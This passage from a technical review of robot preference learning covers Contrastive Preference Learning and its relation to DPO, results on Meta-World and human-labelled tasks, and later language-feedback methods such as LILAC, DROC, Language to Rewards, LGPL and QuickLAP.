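S⁺ is the score of the preferred segment and S⁻ that of the rejected one. Minimising this loss is ordinary supervised learning, so it needs no critic or trial and error. Hejna and colleagues proved that with unlimited answers from people who follow the regret model, CPL finds the best policy. CPL also avoids IPL's problem with shifting rewards, because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to one.

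With α = γ = 1, exp(S) is the probability that the policy takes every action in the segment. Suppose this probability is 0.30 for the preferred segment and 0.10 for the rejected one. The predicted preference is then 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, and the loss is 0.29. A policy with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20 has the same loss, although it stays closer to the recorded behaviour. If each segment is a single action from the same state, the first policy chooses actions that nobody has judged 60% of the time, and the second does so 20% of the time.

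CPL breaks the tie by multiplying S⁻ by a bias term λ between 0 and 1. It adapts this term from a parallel method in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, by An, Lee and colleagues (2023). With λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.72 for the first policy and 0.56 for the second, so training favours the second, which stays closer to the data.

### Results on six robot tasks

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six Meta-World tasks, using 64-step segments recorded from mediocre policies. For the dense datasets, a program compared every pair among 2,500 segments, about 3.1 million pairs. For the sparse datasets, it made 10,000 comparisons among 20,000 segments. The robot's input was either the exact simulation state or camera images. The main baseline, P-IQL, fits a reward model and then trains a policy with an offline RL algorithm. Each cell shows the success rate in percent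 for P-IQL, then CPL.

| Task | States, dense | Images, dense | States, sparse | Images, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 70.6 / 80.0 | 83.7 / 80.0 | 75.0 / 83.2 | 80.0 / 78.5 |
| Button press | 16.2 / 24.5 | 22.1 / 27.5 | 19.5 / 29.8 | 27.2 / 31.3 |
| Door open | 69.0 / 80.0 | 68.0 / 73.6 | 79.0 / 77.9 | 74.8 / 70.2 |
| Drawer open | 71.1 / 83.6 | 76.0 / 80.3 | 76.2 / 79.1 | 80.3 / 79.5 |
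| Plate slide | 49.6 / 61.1 | 51.2 / 57.3 | 55.5 / 56.4 | 54.8 / 61.0 |
| Sweep into | 60.6 / 70.4 | 67.7 / 68.3 | 73.4 / 81.2 | 72.5 / 72.0 |
| Average | 56.2 / 66.6 | 61.5 / 64.5 | 63.1 / 67.9 | 64.9 / 65.4 |

CPL's average lead was about ten points with states and dense labels, but only half a point with images and sparse labels, the combination closest to a real robot learning from people. CPL still needed less computing there. Training from images took 10.2 hours rather than 16.5 on the same graphics card, and used 2.1 million parameters rather than 9.6 million. With states, CPL also beat PPO, a standard RL algorithm, in nine of 12 comparisons, although PPO could practise for another 3.84 million steps.

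These success rates come from the best point of each averaged learning curve. Hejna and colleagues chose this measure because supervised methods can overfit if training runs too long. In practice, someone would have to find that point by testing the robot during training.

A bigger concern is that the program generated the answers from the regret model, using a policy trained to 100% success. The artificial users therefore behaved just as CPL assumes, while P-IQL assumes summed reward. Hejna and colleagues reply that regret-based answers should help P-IQL, because a reward model trained on them learns an approximation of the advantage, an insight they extend from Knox and colleagues' *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). Using the exact advantage as a reward leads to the same best policy and makes RL easier, because it shows immediately whether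 each action was good. The reply is convincing about the exact advantage, but P-IQL had only an approximation. The reply also leaves open how well CPL works when people don't follow the regret model.

The only evidence on that came from four of the human-labeled datasets used to test IPL, and it was mixed. On Hopper medium-expert, CPL scored 109.1 against 88.6 for P-IQL, though Hejna and Sadigh's re-tuned reward model had reached 103.0 there. CPL also beat P-IQL on Hopper replay (72.4 against 60.2) and Walker medium-expert (109.2 against 99.9), but did much worse on Walker replay (48.3 against 71.6). Hejna and colleagues suspect that these labels don't fit the regret model, because a single person gave them by following rules planned in advance.

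CPL also needed extra labels when each dataset had only 100 or 500 answers, so Hejna and colleagues first trained a network to predict which of two whole segments the person would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs. The network isn't a reward model, since it doesn't score single steps, but its errors can affect the policy in much the same way.

### The link to language models

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and others at Stanford introduced in 2023, fine-tunes language models on preferences without a separate reward model. Hejna and colleagues showed that DPO is a special case of Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) in which both segments have one step and start from the same state. Here the state is the user's prompt and the action is the model's entire answer.

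Since nothing follows the answer, its advantage is its reward minus the value of the prompt, r(s, a) − V\*(s). That value is the same for both answers, so it cancels out, leaving the Bradley-Terry formula applied to their rewards. Regret and summed reward therefore predict the same preferences here, and the choice matters only in longer interactions.

DPO also keeps the model close to a reference model μ, usually the model before fine-tuning, by replacing log π in the CPL loss with log(π / μ). Suppose the reference model gave each of two answers a probability of 0.2, and training has moved the preferred one to 0.3 and the other to 0.1. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, so with α = 1 the predicted preference is again 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. One version of IPL leads to the same formula, because without a next state the Q-value is the reward.

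### Do people follow the regret model?

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked whether people can be taught to answer the way an algorithm assumes they do. In one experiment, they trained one group of ten to judge segments by regret and another to judge them by summed reward. Both groups followed their assigned model more closely than an untrained group (p < 0.01), and the regret group's answers also produced better reward functions. But when people trained in one game judged another, only the summed-reward training carried over. The researchers suspect that regret was too tiring to compute while learning a new game. Although regret may describe untrained people better, it is harder to teach.

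CPL scores each action as if the best policy would take over afterwards. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, another group (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) argues that true regret also depends on the policy that produced the segment, because a good action is worth less if the robot's next actions are poor. If recordings come from several policies, CPL may attribute differences in skill to chance. The group's method labels each segment with its policy, and they report better results than earlier methods in simulated control tasks.

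In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) raise the more basic problem that people may not know what the best policy would do. They assume only that a viewer can guess how the robot on screen will continue. Their method also needs no reward model, but it collects new behaviour and answers during training, whereas CPL learns from a fixed dataset. In simulated robot control and language-model fine-tuning, their method beat an online version of DPO and two other methods in most settings, and its lead grew with task length.

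Two safety papers, *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), build on CPL. Hejna and colleagues also hoped to use CPL for multi-turn conversations, but in 2023 they knew of no preference dataset for such conversations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later wrote that preference training for language models still rarely covered multi-turn interactions.

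Researchers have applied the multi-step form of DPO to vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained models that take images and an instruction and output robot actions. In *GRAPE* (2024), Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a VLA called OpenVLA by comparing whole trajectories, including failed ones. They ranked the trajectories with automatic scores, partly based on goals that a vision-language model proposed for each stage of the task, so the preferences did not come directly from people.

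## 2023 to 2026: Language feedback and robots built on large pretrained models

Large pretrained language and vision models gave robots a prior, a rough estimate of what a task involves before anyone gives feedback. They also let people give that feedback in ordinary language, so a person could start a robot with a command and then correct it by saying "a bit to the left" while it moved.

Sadigh's work from this period came from several groups. Her Stanford group led the papers on spoken-style corrections and on combining language with rankings. The papers on reward code and on judging progress from video came from Google DeepMind, with Sadigh as one of many co-authors. Large consortia built the biggest datasets and the general-purpose robot policies.

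### Corrections during motion

Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, a lab-led paper, let people correct a robot arm while steering it with a joystick. The arm's hand can move in three directions and rotate in three more, but the joystick has only two axes. Their system, LILAC, uses language to set what those axes do:

action = B · z

z holds the two joystick values and B is a 6 × 2 table of numbers. A small neural network computes B from the user's latest sentence and, where relevant, the positions of the robot and the objects. After "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the stick down moves the hand towards the book. If the book arrives at the shelf crooked, the user says "tilt down a little bit" and the same stick now controls the tilt. Pressing a button restores the earlier controls.

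The network learned from 50 demonstrations of five desk tasks, plus corrections that took under two hours to record. GPT-3 helped the network learn more from this small dataset by labelling which sentences depend on the objects in the scene. "Towards the blue marker" does, but "to the left" means the same thing wherever the objects are, so the network ignores the scene for that phrase and can learn it from one example.

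Twelve students each tried three of the tasks with LILAC, an earlier version without corrections, and an autonomous policy that imitated the demonstrations. LILAC had the highest success rate at every stage, and its lead was significant for grasping, moving the object and finishing the task (p < 0.05). Participants also preferred it on six of seven survey measures. The comparison with the earlier version is more informative because the autonomous policy, with only about ten demonstrations per task to imitate, was easy to beat.

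Some participants did most of the task in correction mode, moving one axis at a time, which made LILAC little better than an ordinary joystick. LILAC also interprets each sentence separately, so it can't handle "undo that" or "no, the other way". It doesn't use past corrections to improve.

### Remembering corrections

In *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections*, Zha, Cui and colleagues (2023) addressed the last two problems with a system called DROC. Stanford led this work too, with co-authors from Google DeepMind. GPT-4 plans the task and writes code for each step, and a person interrupts when something goes wrong. For example, a one-armed robot told to put scissors in a closed drawer might reach for the scissors before opening the drawer.

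1. The user says "You should open the drawer first". GPT-4 classifies this as a mistake in the plan and writes a new plan. It would treat "move a little bit to the right" as a mistake in the movement and rewrite the code for that step.
2. If the next correction is "a bit more", GPT-4 looks up the previous exchange to find out what there should be more of.
3. When the step succeeds, GPT-4 summarises what may be useful again, such as the fact that the robot can hold only one thing at a time, or the grip that worked on this drawer.
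4. For a new task, the system searches its notes for similar tasks and then compares images of the objects. A drawer with a horizontal handle needs a different grip from one with a knob, and the words "open the drawer" don't distinguish them.

On a real arm, DROC needed less than half as many corrections in the first round as Code as Policies, in which a language model writes robot code directly and treats each correction as a new instruction. After two rounds, DROC needed few or no corrections. In seven scenarios that tested whether lessons about plans carried over to a different task, DROC averaged between 0 and 0.67 corrections on the new task, depending on the kind of lesson. A version that could only reuse saved plans averaged between 1 and 1.5.

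Each scenario had only three trials, and three of the authors gave the corrections in the tests of individual skills. They knew what the system could interpret, so a novice might need more attempts.

### Turning language into reward code

LILAC changes the controls and DROC changes plans and code, but neither produces a reward function. Kwon and colleagues had used GPT-3's outputs about the agent's behaviour as the reward. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023), Yu, Gileadi and colleagues instead had GPT-4 write the reward function as code. This was a Google DeepMind project, and the paper lists Sadigh's contributions as advising and writing.

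GPT-4 works in two stages. It first expands the user's request into a detailed description of the motion by filling in a template. It then turns the description into code that sets the targets and weights in

R = −Σ wᵢ · n(rᵢ)

Each rᵢ measures how far the robot is from one target, n turns that gap into a penalty, and wᵢ sets the weight of that penalty. For body height, r is the current height minus the target height. If the user asks the robot to lift its paw "even higher", GPT-4 only has to raise one target.

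A planner called MuJoCo MPC then searches a simulation for the actions that earn the most reward, carries out the first one and plans again. This needs no training run, so the user sees the result immediately and can adjust it. Four instructions were enough to get a simulated four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk.

The method solved 90% of 17 simulated tasks, and Code as Policies solved 50%. Nine of the tasks were for the four-legged robot and eight were for an arm with a five-fingered hand. The researchers gave Code as Policies three movement skills per robot, such as walking or opening the hand, and more skills would presumably have narrowed the gap. But Yu and colleagues' method also relied on experts, who had designed the template and the reward terms. Without the motion description, GPT-4 often included a reward for an open drawer but left out a reward for moving the hand to the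 handle.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), from outside the lab, removed the fixed list of reward terms by having GPT-4 write rewards as free-form Python. RL then trained a policy on them. On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, these policies did about as well as, or better than, policies trained on experts' rewards. Users could also watch the result and comment on it. When "lie down" left a four-legged robot on its back, for instance, the user could explain which way up it should be. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised success from zero to nearly 100% in the best setting, though the comments came from the researchers themselves.

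The approach is better suited to simulators than to homes. *DrS* (2024), a paper on reusable rewards, points out that Text2Reward assumes access to the tasks' source code. The benchmarks' expert rewards are also public, so GPT-4 may have seen some of them in training.

### A language model proposes and a person ranks

Yu and colleagues noted that some requests, such as "walk gracefully", are hard to put into more precise words. People may still recognise a graceful walk when they see one. LGPL, a lab-led method introduced by Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025) in *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, therefore uses language to find plausible candidates and rankings to choose among them.

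1. Before meeting any user, the researchers train one policy in simulation to walk in many ways. Five numbers, ω, tell it how: the speed, the pitch of the body and a score for each of three gaits (trotting, pacing and bounding).
2. The user asks for a style, such as "happy". GPT-4, which has seen a few styles that an expert translated into numbers, proposes several versions of ω.
3. The robot performs them and the user ranks them. A ranking of four gives six pairwise comparisons.
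4. The program adjusts ω until the Bradley-Terry model best explains the ranking. The robot then walks with the new ω, without further training.

The program also creates more training data by cutting each performance into short segments and assuming that the user's preference between performances holds for every pair of segments. The extra examples contain no new feedback from the user. Four ranked performances can be enough mainly because the program has only five numbers to learn and GPT-4 gives it sensible starting values.

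In simulation, an expert chose the correct ω for five emotions and a program did the ranking. The mean squared error was 0.223 for LGPL, 0.455 for rankings of random candidates and 0.821 for GPT-4 alone. In two studies, people then rated how well the robot matched the requested style on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Method | Videos of five set emotions (11 people) | Live feedback on users' own requests (5 people) |
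|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 4.33 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4 with further verbal feedback | not tested | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 ranks its own candidates | 3.90 | not tested |
| Person ranks random candidates | 4.44 | 4.0 |
| LGPL | 5.46 | 5.5 |

A program supplied the rankings in the first study, so only the second tested LGPL with human feedback. In the second study, ranking four walks helped more than continuing to describe the walk in words, but five people are too few to confirm this. Clark and colleagues also expect LGPL to need more answers as ω grows, because both GPT-4's guessing and the preference learning become harder. LGPL can only find styles that its five numbers can express, much as the lab's 2021 methods could only learn preferences that their features captured.

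### Judging progress from shuffled video

Rankings require a person to watch every candidate. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) had a vision-language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, judge robot videos instead. Google DeepMind led the project, and co-authors Hejna and Sadigh were affiliated with both Google DeepMind and Stanford.

The model estimates what percentage of the task is complete in each frame. These estimates work as a simple value function, since states closer to the goal get higher numbers. But when Ma and colleagues showed the model the frames in order, the numbers rose steadily whether or not the robot was succeeding. The model could apparently produce them from the order of the frames alone.

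They solved this by shuffling the frames. The model receives 30 of them, with the first frame of the video marked as a reference point because many videos look equally plausible backwards. It has to estimate the progress in each frame from what the frame shows. A program then puts the frames back in order and computes a rank correlation between the estimates and time. A score of 1 means estimated progress always rises, as it should in a good demonstration, and 0 means no relationship.

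On recordings from RT-1, a large Google robot dataset, the average score was 0.74. It fell to −0.08 when the model saw one frame at a time. On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, the median score was 0.12, and it rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one solved example.

Ma and colleagues also used the estimates to train policies on a real two-armed robot. Ordinary imitation makes every recorded action more likely. Their version multiplies the importance of each action by

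exp(τ × (progress after − progress before))

so actions that move the task forward count for more. The number τ sets how strong the effect is, and τ = 0 gives ordinary imitation. The table shows successes in ten trials, with half points and other fractions for partial success.

| Task | Ordinary imitation | Weighted by progress | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over a banana | 5 | 7 | 0.73 |
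| Fold a dress | 7 | 7 | 0.66 |
| Close a laptop | 6.5 | 9 | 0.59 |
| Put a bowl in a rack | 6 | 7 | 0.57 |
| Hand over a pen | 0 | 1.5 | 0.43 |
| Remove gears | 7 | 4.67 | 0.19 |
| Open a drawer | 6 | 4 | 0.09 |

The average rose only slightly, from 54% to 57%. But both losses came on the tasks with the lowest correlations, where the overhead camera didn't show progress clearly. Since the correlation is available before training, developers could use it to decide when to ignore the estimates. The link between low correlations and losses still needs a larger test, because each task had only ten trials. The score also doesn't suit repetitive tasks such as stirring, whose frames have no single correct order.

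### Choosing demonstrations for large policies

Meanwhile, much of robot learning was moving towards large policies trained mainly by imitation. The lab contributed to four of the main projects, all listed for 2024 in Stanford ILIAD's *Publications*. Two were datasets. Open X-Embodiment pools recordings from dozens of academic robot datasets, and DROID is a large collection of household manipulation data. The other two, Octo and OpenVLA, were openly released policies with 18 authors each. Hejna and Sadigh co-wrote Octo. Sadigh also co-wrote OpenVLA, the VLA that GRAPE fine-tuned, as did Siddharth Karamcheti, who had worked on LILAC.

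These were collaborations among many groups, including Sadigh's lab. They used human input differently from the lab's preference work. An imitation policy copies what is in its data, so people influence it by giving demonstrations and by deciding which ones to include. Leaving out a demonstration is equivalent to giving its actions zero weight.

The lab then studied how to choose training data for robots. *Re-Mix*, by Hejna, Sadigh and three colleagues, addressed how much of each dataset to put in the training mixture, and was a finalist for an outstanding paper award at the CoRL conference in 2024. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* followed in 2025, again with Hejna as first author and Sadigh as last. It selected robot data using estimates of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another.

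Ma and colleagues' progress scores show why selection might matter. DROID averaged −0.01, far below RT-1. In many of DROID's low-scoring recordings, the camera missed the robot's motion or something blocked the view. Earlier researchers had also found that leaving DROID out of training improved a large policy. However, each dataset's score came from only 20 recordings, and it depends on how easily Gemini can interpret the video as well as how good the demonstration is.

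### Preferences after large-scale imitation

One could conclude that large-scale training has made preference learning less necessary. Octo and OpenVLA learned a wide range of skills without anyone comparing two trajectories. Stanford ILIAD's publication list up to mid-2026 is consistent with this. The latest paper with "preference" in its title is the LGPL paper from February 2025, and later titles are more often about collecting data, transferring skills between robots and improving policies.

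But imitation has not removed the need for evaluative feedback. In RoboReward's real-robot tests, RL with rewards from a person turned policies that rarely succeeded into ones that usually did. The lab has also returned to RL, with four papers at ICLR 2026, all co-written with Chelsea Finn. They include *EXPO*, on stable training of expressive policies, and *Value Flows*. RL needs a source of reward, so automatic judges such as RoboReward have become useful. Preference tuning of VLAs, as in GRAPE, is another way to improve a policy after imitation.

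Demonstrations also can't show what a new user wants when several ways of doing a task are acceptable. Other groups have continued the lab's work on this problem. Bıyık, now at the University of Southern California, worked with researchers there and at Berkeley on comments such as "move farther from the stove". Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, train a network to represent trajectories and comments as points and directions in the same abstract space. Adding the comment's direction to the trajectory's point gives an imaginary, improved trajectory. The program then learns two things from one comment:

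- The user prefers the improved trajectory to the one on screen.
- The user probably also prefers it to the trajectories that other comments would have produced, since the user could have chosen to mention speed but mentioned the stove.

Ten people used the method to teach a real arm to fetch a spoon without passing over a pan. Language feedback took 11.3% less time per question than pairwise comparisons, including typing, and led to higher ratings of the robot's behaviour over the session (p < 0.05). Nine of the ten people found language time-efficient and one found comparisons time-efficient, but eight found comparisons convenient and six found language convenient. The comparisons used random pairs of trajectories instead of the active selection that Bıyık had developed at Stanford, so the study doesn't show that language is better than well-chosen comparisons. The method also needed 321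 recorded trajectories from the same kitchen set before it could interpret comments.

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, in *QuickLAP*, from MIT, combine language with physical corrections. If a driver steers away from traffic cones, the car may also end up further from a puddle, and the movement alone doesn't reveal which of the two mattered. Saying "stay away from the cones" does. A language model reads the sentence and outputs which features it concerns, how much their weights should change (μ) and how confident it is. For each feature, the new weight is

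θ + [σ² / (Λσ² + 1)] × ΔΦ + [1 / (Λσ² + 1)] × μ

where θ is the old weight, ΔΦ is how much the steering changed the feature, σ² is the uncertainty about the sentence, and Λ is the resistance to changing that weight, which is high for features the sentence doesn't concern. With Λ = 1, a perfectly clear sentence (σ² = 0) decides the update alone. At σ² = 1 the sentence and the steering count equally, and at σ² = 9 the steering gets 90% of the influence.

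In simulated driving and manipulation, QuickLAP reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with using physical corrections alone and with simpler ways of combining corrections and language. Participants in its user studies found it easier to understand and preferred its behaviour. QuickLAP represents the reward as a weighted sum of known features, as the lab did in 2021, but uses a language model to help interpret the feedback.

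LGPL, QuickLAP and the comparative-language method all adapt a robot to its user from little feedback, but each works within a narrow set of behaviours: five gait settings, a few driving or manipulation features, or a few dozen recorded ways to fetch a spoon. None of the three personalised a general-purpose policy such as Octo or OpenVLA.
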